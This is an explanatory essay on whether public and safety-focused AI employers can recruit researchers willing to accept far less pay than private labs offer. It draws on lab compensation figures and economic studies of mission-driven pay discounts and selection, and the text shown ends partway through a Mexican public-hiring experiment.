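# Accepting Lower Pay for a Mission: Recruitment into Public-Interest and Safety-Focused AI Work

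## What does it mean to accept lower pay for a mission?

Some people accept less pay than they could earn elsewhere because they value what their employer is trying to do. Charities, armies, public hospitals and universities have long relied on such people. A mission, in this sense, is a purpose beyond profit or pay that an employer pursues and a recruit may value for its own sake.

Governments and nonprofits compete for artificial intelligence (AI) researchers with private labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The UK government has run a research body, the AI Security Institute (AISI), since 2023. Several nonprofits test AI models or study how to make them safe, and there are proposals for a large public laboratory that many countries would fund together. Private labs pay far more than these employers, so whether a public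 laboratory could find staff depends on how large a pay cut researchers will take, how many will take it, who they are and how long they stay.

### What private labs pay

The best recent figure comes from company accounts. OpenAI's British subsidiary employed 110 people on average in 2025 and spent £258 million on them, or about £2.3 million each (Ingham, 2026, *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*). Wages and salaries made up £87.3 million of this (roughly £794,000 a head), share awards £168 million (about £1.5 million a head), and pensions and other benefits the rest. The £2.3 million figure is close to a full measure of total pay, meaning salary, bonus, pension contributions and the yearly value of equity (shares, or rights to shares or profits, that staff receive as part of their pay).

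The £2.3 million is only an average, and a few very large awards could pull it well above what a typical employee gets. The subsidiary does commercial work as well as research.

A more widely quoted number is $1.5 million per employee at OpenAI in 2025, across roughly 4,000 staff. The figure originated with the *Wall Street Journal*, and Fore (2026) explains in *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average* that it covers only equity. It excludes salaries, which start above $200,000 for many roles, and bonuses, which CTech says include one-time payments of several million dollars each to some research and engineering staff. It is also less certain than the British figure because, according to Quartz, it comes from financial projections that OpenAI shared with investors.

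Anthropic's costs are of the same order. *Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026) gives an average of $106,920 per employee per month for the third quarter of 2026, or about $1.28 million a year. The monthly figure matches $1.7 billion divided by three months and by the roughly 5,300 people Anthropic employed on 30 September, a headcount reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). Anthropic had about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and was growing fast, so its average headcount over the quarter was probably lower and the true cost per person somewhat higher. Most of the growth in the bill comes from equity. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's stock-based compensation rose by $1.9 billion from a year earlier, while its cash pay rose by $510 million.

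OpenAI now spends well over $1 million a year on its average employee, and probably much more on a sought-after researcher. Spending at this level is new. By Fore's comparison, Google's stock compensation before it went public in the early 2000s averaged about a quarter of a million dollars per employee after adjusting for inflation, one-sixth of OpenAI's. Evidence from earlier decades on how people accept lower pay for meaningful work mostly concerns much smaller pay gaps.

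### The decision rule

A person's outside offer is the best job they could have taken instead. Take someone choosing between a mission job and an outside offer from a private lab. Let w_M be total pay in the mission job and w_P total pay at the private lab. Let v be the most money, per year, that the person would give up for everything else the mission job offers. The person takes the mission job if

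w_M + v ≥ w_P.

The pay discount is the share of the outside offer's total pay that the person gives up:

d = (w_P − w_M) / w_P.

Suppose a public institute offers a researcher £120,000 and a private lab offers her £400,000. The gap is £280,000, a 70% discount on the private lab's salary. She joins the institute if everything else about it is worth at least £280,000 a year to her.

In economics, a compensating differential is a difference in pay that offsets other differences in how attractive two jobs are. For this researcher it equals v, the pay gap at which she would be indifferent between the two jobs. Her choice alone doesn't reveal v. If she accepts, v is at least £280,000, and she might have accepted a salary of £60,000. If she declines, v is below £280,000, perhaps only slightly. So we can't assume that the discounts people accepted to take mission jobs equal the value they put on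 the mission.

Dividing both sides of the rule by w_P shows that she accepts if d ≤ v / w_P. Suppose her v is £300,000. She takes the institute's £120,000 over the lab's £400,000 because the gap is £280,000. If the lab then raises its offer to £500,000 and her v stays the same, the gap grows to £380,000 and she declines the institute's offer. Rising pay at private labs can therefore leave a public institute without staff even if nobody's motives change.

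That argument assumes v is fixed, but it may not be. An extra £100,000 matters less to someone who already has plenty, so people with high offers (or with savings from an earlier lab job) may be willing to give up more. A 70% discount on £2.3 million leaves £690,000 a year, while the same discount on £60,000 leaves £18,000, which few people could live on in London. Applying a percentage from one pay level to another without checking what it leaves the person to live on would be a mistake.

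Equity makes w_P uncertain. Suppose the lab's £400,000 is £150,000 in salary and £250,000 a year in shares. If the shares turn out worthless, the researcher who chose the institute gave up £30,000 a year, a discount of 20%. If they triple in value, she gave up £780,000, or 87%. She had to decide before knowing what the shares would be worth, so the rule should use the value she put on them at the time, which could be well below the lab's own valuation if she dislikes risk or can't sell them for years.

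How much a person gives up also depends on when they leave, because stock grants usually vest (become the employee's own) in stages over several years. Fore cites an investor's estimate that research scientists at a well-funded startup can receive grants of $2 million to $4 million. A $4 million grant vesting over four years adds $1 million to yearly total pay. Someone who leaves a lab loses only the shares that have not yet vested. Quartz notes that OpenAI has dropped its six-month wait before new employees' equity starts to vest, so even people who leave after a short stay now keep some equity.

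### What besides the mission a person may be paying for

The term v covers everything about the mission job other than its pay, and the mission is only one part of that. A researcher may also have a taste for science, meaning that she values choosing her own problems and publishing the results, whatever the employer's mission. A government institute may give her access she could not get elsewhere, such as to unreleased models from several competing companies or to the officials who write the rules. She may want to work with particular colleagues. The job may bring her a reputation she enjoys, and it may raise her pay later. If she works at a private lab and has come to think its work harmful, she may also be relieved to leave.

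Only the first of these is mission in the strict sense. The others can lead someone who is indifferent to the employer's purpose to accept the same discount. Later career value is the clearest example. Suppose the researcher spends two years at the institute and gives up £280,000 a year, or £560,000 in total. If her time there then raises her pay by £100,000 a year for six years, she gets back £600,000. Ignoring interest, she comes out £40,000 ahead, so the 70% discount is not evidence of her devotion to the public good.

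It matters which part is doing the work, because each responds to different things:

- A private lab can satisfy a taste for science by letting its staff publish, and the public employer then loses that advantage.
- Access depends on agreements with companies and governments, which can lapse.
- Career value shrinks if people stay for good, since they never collect it.
- Relief at leaving a lab pushes a person out of one job without pulling them into any particular other one. A university or an unrelated startup would provide it just as well.

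The value of the mission itself should last as long as the recruit believes that the employer is pursuing it and that her own work helps. That makes it more durable than the rest in some ways, but disappointment with the employer or with her own work could weaken it.

One way to separate the parts is to ask what the person would do if one were missing. Would she take the same pay cut for an institute with equal freedom to publish and the same colleagues, but a purpose she found dull? Would she stay if the purpose remained but she lost access to unreleased models? People's own answers are weak evidence, since almost everyone would rather be thought principled than ambitious. Experiments that change one feature of a job offer at a time give better evidence, though few involve people with offers like those from private labs.

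Because v is a difference between two jobs, it also depends on what private labs offer besides money: large amounts of computing power, strong colleagues, and missions of their own. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires*, reports that OpenAI's job listings emphasise mission alignment alongside technical depth, and that Anthropic has started asking candidates what they would do if its stock fell to zero. That question makes sense for a company that worries about attracting people who come mainly for the money. Somebody who believes that the best place to make AI safe is inside the company building it may value the lab's mission more than the institute's. For that person the mission part of v is negative, and a public employer would have to pay more than the lab to overcome it.

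Returning to the example, suppose the researcher values the institute's freedom to publish at £60,000 a year, the later career benefit at £80,000 and the relief of leaving the lab at £50,000, but would pay £40,000 to keep her present colleagues. These sum to £150,000. The mission then has to be worth at least £130,000 to her for the institute to get her, which is less than half of the gap. (Real preferences don't add up this neatly, since good colleagues may be worth more to someone who believes in the work.)

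### Why individual cases mislead

Stories of people who turned down fortunes to do public work are easy to find. They are evidence that some people will do it, but they don't reliably show how much less an employer can expect to pay.

Observers rarely know a recruit's outside offer. They usually know what the mission job pays and compare it with an average from a private lab, such as the £2.3 million above. But a recruit who came from a university post may never have had a lab offer. If the best alternative was a lectureship at £70,000, joining the institute at £120,000 was a pay rise, not a 70% discount. For a star researcher, the average may instead understate what they could earn elsewhere. Kabir mentions one whom Meta recruited with a package reportedly worth more than $1 billion, and who left after a year. Previous salary is a common substitute for the outside offer, but an employer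 that wants to keep someone may raise its offer once the person threatens to leave.

Interviews with people who accepted lower pay leave out those who declined it. Suppose an institute offers jobs to 50 lab researchers at a 70% pay cut and five accept. Interviews with those five would suggest that lab researchers will take such a cut for the mission, even though nine in ten declined. The number of offers made is rarely public. Even a full record of offers would miss people who saw the advertised salary and never applied, and a survey of current staff misses those who joined and soon left.

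The last problem is the difference between the average recruit and the next one needed. Five equally able researchers might each have a lab offer of £400,000 but place different values on what the institute offers besides pay.

| Researcher | v | Lowest pay they would accept | Largest discount they would accept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | £350,000 | £50,000 | 87.5% |
| B | £300,000 | £100,000 | 75% |
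| C | £280,000 | £120,000 | 70% |
| D | £150,000 | £250,000 | 37.5% |
| E | £50,000 | £350,000 | 12.5% |

At £120,000 the institute gets A, B and C, each at a discount of 70%. To hire D, it has to offer £250,000, a discount of 37.5%. An observer who saw only the first three hires might conclude that 70% is the going rate, and would have no way to predict D's figure.

Hiring D can cost the institute more than D's salary. If the institute has a single pay scale, as public employers often do, it must raise A, B and C to £250,000 as well. Its annual pay bill then goes from £360,000 to £1 million, so hiring D adds £640,000 a year, well above the £400,000 the private lab was offering. Paying only D the higher salary would avoid this, but colleagues would then earn very different amounts for the same work.

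## How large a pay cut do workers and scientists accept?

Most studies that measure this trade-off find that people will give up 10% to 25% of their pay for work they find more worthwhile. One experiment found 44%, but in a small sample of freelancers bidding for data-entry jobs. None of the studies tested a pay cut like the 70% in the example above, so they are better evidence of what a typical person does at a modest pay gap than of who would accept a very large one.

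### What biologists gave up to publish

Scientists who move into industry often have to choose between higher pay and the right to publish. Stern (1999), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, estimated the price of that right from the job offers of biologists, most of them finishing postdoctoral posts (temporary research jobs that usually follow a PhD). He surveyed 107 biologists in 1998 and 1999 and kept the 66 who had at least two research offers. They had 166 offers in total, from established firms, startups, medical centres, universities and a few government employers, with an average salary of about $62,000.

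Across all the offers, jobs that allowed publishing paid about the same as jobs that didn't. When Stern compared only offers made to the same person, the jobs that allowed publishing paid about 25% less.

The two comparisons differ because able scientists get higher offers from all employers and are also more likely to join ones that allow publishing. Suppose one biologist is offered $90,000 by a firm that bans publishing and $70,000 by one that allows it, while a less sought-after biologist is offered $60,000 and $46,000. Each would lose 22% or 23% by choosing to publish. But if the first takes the publishing job and the second takes the other one, an observer who sees only the jobs they hold will see a publishing scientist earning $70,000 and a non-publishing one earning $60,000, and may conclude that publishing raises pay. In Stern's sample, a biologist at the 75th percentile attracted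 offers almost 40% above those of the median biologist, which is enough to hide a 25% discount. Comparing average pay at a public institute and a private lab has the same flaw unless the two employ equally able people.

The discount shrinks as the comparison gets stricter. Stern estimated differences in the logarithm of salary, and the last column converts them into percentages.

| Offers compared | Estimate | Discount for publishing |
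| --- | --- | --- |
| All offers, whoever received them | +0.03 | None |
| Offers to the same person | −0.27 | 24% |
| Same person, allowing for bonus, stock options and promotion prospects | −0.24 | 21% |
| Same person, also allowing for type of employer | −0.18 | 16% |
| Same person, also excluding academic jobs | −0.14 | 13% |

The 16% and 13% figures are more relevant to a public institute competing with a private lab, since universities pay less for several reasons unrelated to publishing. But these estimates are uncertain because about 91% of the offers allowed publishing, so they depend on roughly ten offers that didn't. The 95% confidence interval for the non-academic figure ranges from a 26% discount to no discount.

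The 25% figure comes from the working paper. The abstract of the published version of *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004) gives no percentage. It reports that science-oriented employers offer lower wages, that this holds among non-academic jobs, and that the finding again depends on comparing offers made to the same person. In *Scientific workforce*, an MIT lecture on the published article, Williams (2015) lists two further checks that supported the finding: accepted offers resembled rejected ones, and people with several offers resembled people with only one.

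It is harder to say how much of the discount reflects a taste for science. A firm may let its scientists publish because this gives it earlier access to other people's discoveries, and it may share some of the gain with its scientists through higher pay. In that case, the discount understates how much they value publishing. But Williams notes that career concerns could produce the same result as a love of science. Freedom to choose projects was also associated with lower pay. Jobs that let the biologists continue their postdoctoral research paid 22% less, but the gap fell to about 10% and was no longer statistically significant once Stern controlled for other features of the offer and the type of employer.

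A researcher with a £400,000 offer from a private lab would still need at least £300,000 even if she accepted the full 25% cut, well above the £120,000 the institute is paying.

### How much scientists differ

The same average pay cut can result from many people accepting small cuts or a few accepting large ones. Sauermann and Roach (2014), in *Not all scientists pay to be scientists*, surveyed more than 1,900 science and engineering PhD candidates who were about to enter the job market. Over a third of those most likely to look for industrial research jobs would have given up publishing without extra pay, while some candidates would not have given it up for almost any salary.

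A survey can reveal this spread because it asks each person for a price. *The Price of Silence*, an earlier survey of 1,400 junior life scientists by Sauermann and Roach, asked for the lowest salary each would accept from firms that differed only in their publishing rules. The difference between a person's answers is what publishing is worth to that person, which job offers alone can't show. The method's weakness is that the choices are hypothetical, so someone who says no salary would make her stop publishing might still accept a real offer.

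The surveys seem to contradict Stern. If a third of applicants don't care about publishing, a firm that bans it could fill its posts from that third without paying extra, and the discount ought to disappear. The results may differ because most of Stern's biologists had chosen to stay in research posts for some years after their PhDs. Roach and Sauermann found in *A taste for science?* (2010) that PhD students who prefer industry have a weaker taste for science and care more about salary. *Not All Scientists pay to be Scientists*, a 2011 working paper by Sauermann and Roach, suggests that firms that want publications may have to pay some scientists extra to produce them.

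The candidates who valued publishing most, measured in pay, tended to have trained at top institutions or to rate their own ability highly. Letting them publish did not make them cheaper to hire than other candidates, because they expected higher pay from any employer.

Roach and Sauermann (2011) report in *The Price of Silence* that scientists who valued publications mainly for their job prospects would give them up for less money than scientists who wanted to advance knowledge. That makes sense, since more pay now can replace the prospect of more pay later but not a contribution to science. By the same reasoning, a private lab should find it harder to win back a person with higher pay if they joined a public institute for its purpose rather than for the reputation.

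For a small employer, how much people differ in the pay cut they would accept matters more than the average. Two groups of 4,000 researchers might both be willing, on average, to give up 10% of their pay for a mission. In the first group, everyone would accept a cut of up to 10%. In the second, 80% would accept no cut, 15% would accept up to 40% and 5% would accept up to 80%. An institute that pays 70% less than the private labs could recruit nobody from the first group and 200 people from the second.

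Startups seem to attract so many PhDs that they can pick the most talented applicants, according to a summary by the business school ESMT Berlin (2023) of later research by Roach and Sauermann. A public institute might do the same if enough people wanted to work there.

Surveys are least reliable at the extremes, though. Careless or boastful answers make preferences look more spread out than they are, and a small employer would be relying on the people who gave the most unusual answers. The 200 people in the example would also have to be good at the job and want to work for this particular institute.

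### Experiments with an employer's social aims

In *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements*, Burbano (2016) studied something closer to mission than the studies of publishing did. Burbano told only some workers about an employer's good works. None of the workers knew they were in an experiment.

Burbano ran the first experiment on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for small payments. Posing as a company, she recruited 500 workers in the United States and kept 434 after removing duplicates and careless answers. While they waited to hear whether they qualified for a one-minute image task, about four-fifths saw a message about the company's donations to charity, and the rest did not. Each worker then marked which payments between 0 and 30 cents they would accept for the task. A random draw set the actual payment, and only those who had marked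 it as acceptable did the work and got paid. This gave workers a reason to answer honestly, because overstating their price could lose them work they wanted, and understating it might mean working for less than they thought the task was worth.

Workers who saw no message wanted 15.8 cents on average, and those who saw one wanted 14.0 cents. This difference of about 12% is only marginally significant. The difference was much larger among workers with perfect approval ratings from past employers, who asked for about 7 cents more than others when they saw no message. The message removed about 6 cents of that premium. This result would matter a lot to a public institute that wants the best people, but the comparison group included only about 23 workers with perfect ratings.

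In the second experiment, which used larger sums, a real startup advertised two data-entry jobs on Elance, a freelance marketplace. Some applicants read that the company wanted to have a positive impact on the community and the environment. Of the 79 people who submitted bids, those who had read this asked for $73 on average, 44% less than the $131 the others asked for.

A few very high bids account for part of that gap. The median bid was 38% lower among applicants who read the message. The estimated reduction is 28% when calculated from the logarithm of the bids, which gives less weight to extreme values, and adjusted for differences between applicants (Burbano reads the coefficient of −0.33 directly as 33%). This estimate is only marginally significant. By chance, the group that read the message had more applicants from Asia and fewer from the United States, although the effect remained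 when Burbano adjusted for this. The message mentioned excellent customer service as well as social aims, which may explain some of the effect. Applicants with degrees appeared to respond more strongly, but the difference was not statistically significant, so the evidence that better workers care more comes almost entirely from the first experiment.

Neither experiment closely resembles a career decision. A worker's willingness to give up two cents on a one-minute task is weak evidence of whether someone would give up £280,000 a year. The employers were also ordinary companies whose good works had little to do with the tasks. Someone whose own research served a mission might value that mission much more than these workers valued a donation to charity.

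The workers may not have been responding to the good works themselves. In a survey after the first experiment, those who took the donations as a sign that the company treated its workers well had asked for 3.9 cents less than those who didn't. The gap was still 2.8 cents after Burbano controlled for other reactions. Feeling good about the donations made no clear difference. These are correlations, but they fit the behaviour of the top-rated workers, who responded most strongly to messages that only described the donations and less to those that invited them to choose the charity. A worker on such a site has to trust an unknown company to pay and rate her fairly, so even a purely selfish worker would accept a little less from one that seemed decent. A researcher choosing between AISI and OpenAI knows far more about both, so she would learn less from the same message.

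*Mission of the Company, Prosocial Attitudes and Job Preferences* (Non, Rohde and colleagues, 2021) summarises an experiment by Kesternich and colleagues (2020) that made a job's description sound more meaningful. This lowered the wage people would accept by 18% among those who had earlier said that meaning was important to them and by 14% among the unemployed, but had no effect on anyone else. Like the surveys of PhD candidates, this suggests that a purpose has a large effect on some people and none on others.

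### Engineering students and companies with a mission

Non and colleagues studied 1,498 master's students in science and engineering at the two largest technical universities in the Netherlands, a group more like the recruits a public laboratory would want. In each of five rounds, students ranked three imaginary jobs that varied at random in eight respects, including salary, job security, autonomy, workload and the focus of the employer. Because salary varied too, the researchers could estimate how much pay would make up for a less attractive employer.

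On average, the students would give up €170 a month after tax to work for a company that aimed at innovation as well as profit, and €220 for one that aimed at social responsibility and sustainability. Starting pay in the sector was typically between €1,800 and €2,200, so these cuts are about 8.5% and 11% of a typical salary.

The students preferred companies that combined profit with a wider aim to nonprofits, a category that covered government, universities, research institutes and charities. The paper is inconsistent about how nonprofits compared with companies that pursued only profit. Its introduction reports no clear preference between the two, but its results section reports that the students preferred nonprofits.

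This makes it harder for a public employer to compete with private labs that advertise their own missions. Even at the same salary, being public alone would probably not attract students like these.

Employers with social aims appealed especially to women, more altruistic students and less competitive students. ECONtribute (2022), the research cluster that issued the working paper, concludes that a sustainability-minded company must pay more to attract competitive people.

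The choices were hypothetical, though Non and colleagues cite reassuring evidence on this, including a study in which MBA students' choices in such an exercise strongly predicted the jobs they took four months later. Only 10% of the students whom the researchers approached at one university and 15% at the other gave usable answers. The narrow salary range is a more serious limit for our purposes. Salaries in the experiment ran only from about €1,800 to €2,200, so nobody could accept a cut of more than about 18%. A student who would have worked for half pay to fight climate change would look much the same in these data as one who would have given up €400.

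### Pay in American job postings

If graduates accept less pay for a mission, employers should be able to offer less. In *Values and Inequality*, Wilmers and Zhang (2022) compared online job postings in the United States that appealed to social good with standard postings that had identical job requirements. The prosocial postings advertised lower pay for jobs that required a college degree, but there was no difference for jobs that didn't.

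Wilmers and Zhang had predicted this pattern, reasoning that graduates are more willing than others to sacrifice pay for social impact. It also fits the point that the same percentage cut is harder to bear on a low income. They estimate that the gap reduces the college wage premium, the extra pay graduates earn over non-graduates, by around 5%. That is 5% of the premium, not of graduates' pay, so if graduates earned 60% more than non-graduates, the premium would fall to 57%. The estimate covers the whole economy, where most jobs are not prosocial, so the effect on an individual prosocial job must be larger.

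The study uses real vacancies, whereas the experiments on mission use only small tasks. But two postings with identical requirements may attract people of different ability, a problem Stern solved by comparing offers made to the same person. The pay gap overstates the true discount if mission-driven employers hire weaker candidates, and understates it if they attract stronger ones. Advertised pay may also differ from the pay finally agreed.

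### Do applicants value the mission, or are they embarrassed to ask for more?

Pay at mission-driven employers may also be low because applicants feel it would be crass to ask for more, even if they want just as much money as they would anywhere else. According to Marketplace's *Job-seekers lowball salary asks at “altruistic” companies*, research by Insiya Hussain, a management professor at the University of Texas at Austin, found that messages about social impact made prospective employees 30% less likely to negotiate their starting salary. Hussain attributes this to a norm that money taints attempts to do good. The effect appeared with companies as well as nonprofits.

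Under this explanation, v could be zero. The applicant accepts a low salary because she doesn't ask for a higher one, and the employer would have paid more if she had.

If people accept lower pay because they value the mission, they should do so even when they don't have to ask for anything, but if they are only embarrassed to ask, the effect should disappear in those situations.

| Study | How people expressed their price | Reduction in pay |
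| --- | --- | --- |
| Burbano, image task | Marked acceptable payments before a random draw set the pay | About 12% |
| Non and colleagues | Ranked jobs with fixed salaries | 8.5% to 11% |
| Burbano, data entry | Sent a bid to the employer | 28% to 44% |

People still gave up about a tenth of their pay when there was no negotiation. The pay cut was much larger in the data-entry experiment, the only study where workers had to name a price to the employer, as we would expect if embarrassment added to the effect. This comparison is weak evidence because the experiment was small and differed from the others in many ways. Freelancers who liked the company may have bid low to improve their chances of getting the job. Workers in the image task may also have felt a little greedy about marking only high payments, even though a random draw decided what they got.

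The postings that Wilmers and Zhang studied fit either explanation. Employers set advertised pay before any applicant can negotiate, but they may set it low because they expect applicants not to object.

Less negotiation would probably not lower average pay by much. Suppose half of applicants normally negotiate and raise their pay by 10% by doing so. If 30% fewer negotiate, the share falls from 50% to 35%, and average pay falls by about 1.5%. The gains from negotiating would have to be very large for this to explain a discount of 10% or more.

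Embarrassment about asking for more money does little to help a public institute hire from private labs. Many public employers have fixed pay scales, so there isn't much to negotiate. A researcher with a written offer of £400,000 from a private lab can also turn down the institute's £120,000 without asking anyone for more. Reluctance to bargain can save an employer money on people who would have come anyway, but it doesn't give anyone else a reason to give up £280,000 a year.

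### What AI scientists earn in universities and in industry

AI researchers have long faced a similar choice, because universities pay much less than technology companies. A study summarised by the Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago linked the publications of 42,000 US AI researchers to Census Bureau records of their employers and earnings over two decades.

Researchers who permanently left universities for industry earned 63% more than similar researchers who moved between universities. A typical researcher who left would therefore have had to accept 39% less than their industry pay to stay in academia. That cut was too large for those who left, but we can infer little from it about those who stayed.

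The gap is wider among the highest earners. The highest-paid 1% of AI researchers in industry earned $595,000 in 2001 and $1.94 million by the end of the period, in 2015 dollars. Top academic salaries rose from $301,000 to $392,000, so they went from about half of top industry pay to about a fifth.

Many top professors could not have earned $1.94 million in industry, so the 80% gap overstates the pay cut they accept. Salaries also understate what some of them make, because outside work has accounted for a growing share of AI academics' income since about 2017. A university job also has benefits that a public laboratory might not match, such as tenure and near-complete freedom over what to study.

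The share of AI researchers working in industry rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019. The decision rule predicts such a shift when outside offers rise and the value people put on academic life does not. Higher pay was probably not the only cause. AI research came to need large datasets and expensive hardware, which few universities can afford, so the work itself also became more attractive in industry.

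Young researchers account for most of the increase in moves, and many of them went to companies with at least 1,000 employees that were at least 20 years old. According to the summary, the moves accelerated in 2017, when the paper *Attention Is All You Need* introduced the design behind today's language models. Young researchers have good reasons to go, since they have had less time to save, they have more years to earn the higher pay, and few of them have tenure to lose. A public laboratory recruiting early-career researchers would be competing for the group that has been most willing to leave lower-paid research.

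After the move, the AI researchers who left also wrote 65% fewer papers a year, while their patents rose more than sixfold. By Stern's baseline estimate, a biologist would have needed about 31% more pay to accept a ban on publishing. The AI researchers got a raise twice that size, but the move changed much more than their publishing, and most of them could still publish something.

These earnings records show what AI researchers did when industry offered them more, but not the lowest public salary each would have stayed for. They also mostly cover a period when only star researchers earned seven figures. OpenAI's British subsidiary now spends about as much on its average employee as the top 1% of AI researchers in industry used to earn.

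## Does lower pay attract committed people or lose able ones?

Public employers usually see low pay as a handicap in recruiting. Some economists argue that it also helps mission-driven employers, because the people who accept it are the ones who care about the work. The opposing worry is that low pay drives away the most able people, who have the best outside offers. Experiments on real recruitment mostly support that worry, though none involved research jobs.

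### Low pay as a filter

An employer can test whether applicants write good code, but it can't easily test whether they care about its purpose, since anyone who wants the job has a reason to say so. Accepting less money is harder to fake. If every applicant has the £400,000 lab offer from the earlier example, the institute's £120,000 salary attracts only people who value the rest of the job at £280,000 or more. If the institute paid £390,000, it would also attract people who value the rest of the job at only £10,000, and it might not be able to tell the two groups apart.

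Even in theory, using low pay to select motivated applicants makes posts harder to fill. *Signaling and screening of workers' motivation* (Delfgaauw and Dur, 2007) models a firm that can't observe how motivated its applicants are. A higher advertised wage makes the firm more likely to fill the post, but it lowers the average motivation of applicants because less motivated people now find the job worth applying for. An employer with five posts might be able to wait for the most devoted applicants, but an employer with a thousand probably can't.

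Accepting low pay is also imperfect evidence of commitment. A person may take the job for the career benefits or because she had no better offer. She may also have felt unable to ask for more, as Hussain, Pitesa and colleagues (2024) argue in *Pay Suppression in Social Impact Contexts*.

### A model of motivated workers

*Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* (Besley and Ghatak, 2005) explains why an employer with a mission can pay committed people less. In the model, an employer hires a worker for a project that either succeeds or fails. The worker's effort, e, is the probability of success, and it lowers her payoff by e²/2. The employer can't observe effort, so it pays a fixed wage w, which has to cover her basic needs, and a bonus b if the project succeeds. Success is worth π to the employer. It is worth θ to the worker on top of her bonus if she cares about the mission, and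 θ is zero if she cares only about money.

The worker chooses her effort to maximise

e(b + θ) + w − e²/2,

which gives e = b + θ. The bonus and the mission therefore motivate her in the same way, and the employer can use one in place of the other. The employer's expected gain is

(π − b)(b + θ) − w,

which is highest when b = (π − θ)/2, or when b is zero if the worker values success more than the employer does.

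Suppose π is 0.6. A worker who cares only about money (θ = 0) gets a bonus of 0.3 and puts in effort of 0.3. A worker with θ = 0.2 works harder for a smaller bonus, putting in effort of 0.4 for a bonus of 0.2.

That result holds only while outside offers are poor. Suppose private firms compete for workers, the fixed wage is zero, and success is worth 0.5 to these firms. Competition then pushes the private bonus up to 0.5. To keep the committed worker, the mission employer must raise her bonus from 0.2 to 0.3, which is the private bonus minus θ. If success becomes worth 0.7 to private firms, the mission employer must pay her 0.5. The gap is still 0.2, but it has shrunk from 40% of the private bonus to 29%. Once private firms pay more than 0.8, the mission employer can't afford to hire her, because it would have to pay her more than success is worth to it.

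Besley and Ghatak assume that employers can already see who is committed and that everyone is equally able, so their model doesn't show that low pay is a good way to find committed people or that it drives away able ones. The gains in the model come from matching workers with employers who share their view of the mission. This creates a risk for a public body when a new government changes its mission. Existing staff may lose motivation, and productivity suffers until people who share the new mission replace them.

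### Experiments with pay below the market rate

Chen, Pesch and Wang (2020), in *Selection Benefits of Below-Market Pay in Social-Mission Organizations*, tested whether low pay screens for commitment in an experiment on Mechanical Turk, the site Burbano used. Each worker chose between an ordinary ten-minute job for $1 and a similar job that also raised up to $2 for the American Cancer Society, depending on how well the worker did. The charity job paid 80 cents in one group and $1.20 in the other. Gies College of Business' *In social missions, low pay augurs high performance, study suggests* (2020) reports that 38% of the 80-cent group chose the charity job.

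The task was to find a particular letter in blocks of 54 random letters. Workers who had chosen the charity job at 80 cents scored 19.6 out of 40 on average, and those who had chosen it at $1.20 scored 16.4, a difference of about 20% that was only marginally significant. A repeat of the experiment added a third group, paid $1. The 80-cent workers outscored this group by about 27% and the $1.20 group by about 38%, and both differences were significant.

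When Chen and colleagues randomly assigned workers to the 80-cent or $1.20 job, the two groups performed about equally well and cared about the cause to a similar degree. The earlier difference therefore came from who took the job at each rate, rather than from lower pay making people work harder.

In another experiment, workers were paired with someone they knew had chosen the same job. Each decided whether to cooperate, which meant giving something up to benefit the charity. Workers in the 80-cent job cooperated more, apparently because they expected more cooperation from someone who had also accepted lower pay. They also cooperated more on a task that didn't benefit the charity. If the same happens among researchers, colleagues who have all given up lab salaries might trust each other more.

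Conditions in these experiments favored low pay as a filter. Everyone had the same outside offer of $1, so nobody could choose the 80-cent job for lack of a better one, and the task rewarded effort much more than talent. In a column for SF Magazine, the experimenters warn that low pay may attract less skilled people with few alternatives, slow hiring and increase turnover.

Some evidence from real salaries suggests that committed people give up more pay. Temple University (2025) describes a study of nonprofits whose labour costs rose when states increased the minimum wage. Many of their chief executives took pay cuts, and those the researchers expected to believe more strongly in the cause took larger ones. But these people already had their jobs, so the study can't show whom a low salary would attract.

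Low pay may also reduce how hard committed people work once a mission employer has hired them. Armouti-Hansen, Cassar and colleagues (2021), in *Efficiency Wages with Motivated Agents*, ran a laboratory game in which one player offered a wage and another, the worker, decided whether to accept it and how much effort to make. In one version, effort also produced a donation to a charity the worker had chosen. The donation lowered the wage workers would accept and raised their effort at every wage. Higher wages still increased effort, by as much as they did without the donation.

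### Why low pay may lose the ablest people first

The same salary can be a much bigger sacrifice for someone more able. In *Compensation and Intrinsic Motivation in Nonprofit and For-Profit Organizations*, DeVaro, Maxwell and Morita (2016) found that nonprofits in California paid less than for-profit employers and that the gap widened with skill. According to Barigozzi and Raggi (2017), employers may need to pay more to attract skilled applicants, but higher pay may also attract less motivated ones.

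The example below has four researchers. Private labs would pay the able ones £600,000 and the others £400,000. As before, v is the value a person puts on everything the institute offers besides pay, and "committed" means that v is high.

| Researcher | Lab's offer | v | Lowest pay they would accept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Able, committed | £600,000 | £300,000 | £300,000 |
| Able, uncommitted | £600,000 | £50,000 | £550,000 |
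| Less able, committed | £400,000 | £300,000 | £100,000 |
| Less able, uncommitted | £400,000 | £50,000 | £350,000 |

At £120,000, the institute attracts only the less able, committed researcher. The low salary keeps out both uncommitted researchers, but also the able, committed one the institute would most like to hire. At £350,000, everyone except the able, uncommitted researcher would take the job. The applicants are less committed on average, but if the institute tests their ability and hires the best one, it gets someone who is both able and committed.

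Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues (2020) derive this result more generally in *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent*. Even if ability and public spirit are unrelated in the population, the most able applicants tend to be public-spirited, because able people who don't care about the mission take other offers. Higher pay can then attract less committed applicants without the employer hiring any of them. This requires that the employer can recognise ability and that pay stays low enough for able people who don't care about the mission to still prefer their other offers.

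### Higher salaries in Mexico

In 2011, the Mexican government set out to hire 350 agents to improve public services in poor and often violent areas. For *Strengthening State Capabilities* (2013), Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi varied the advertised salary at random. According to J-PAL's *The Role of Financial Incentives in Recruiting Public Sector Employees*, 65 recruitment sites advertised 5,000 pesos a month (about $500) and 41 advertised 3,750. Applicants had earned 4,276 pesos on average in their last job, so the lower salary was 12% below that average and the higher one 17% above it.

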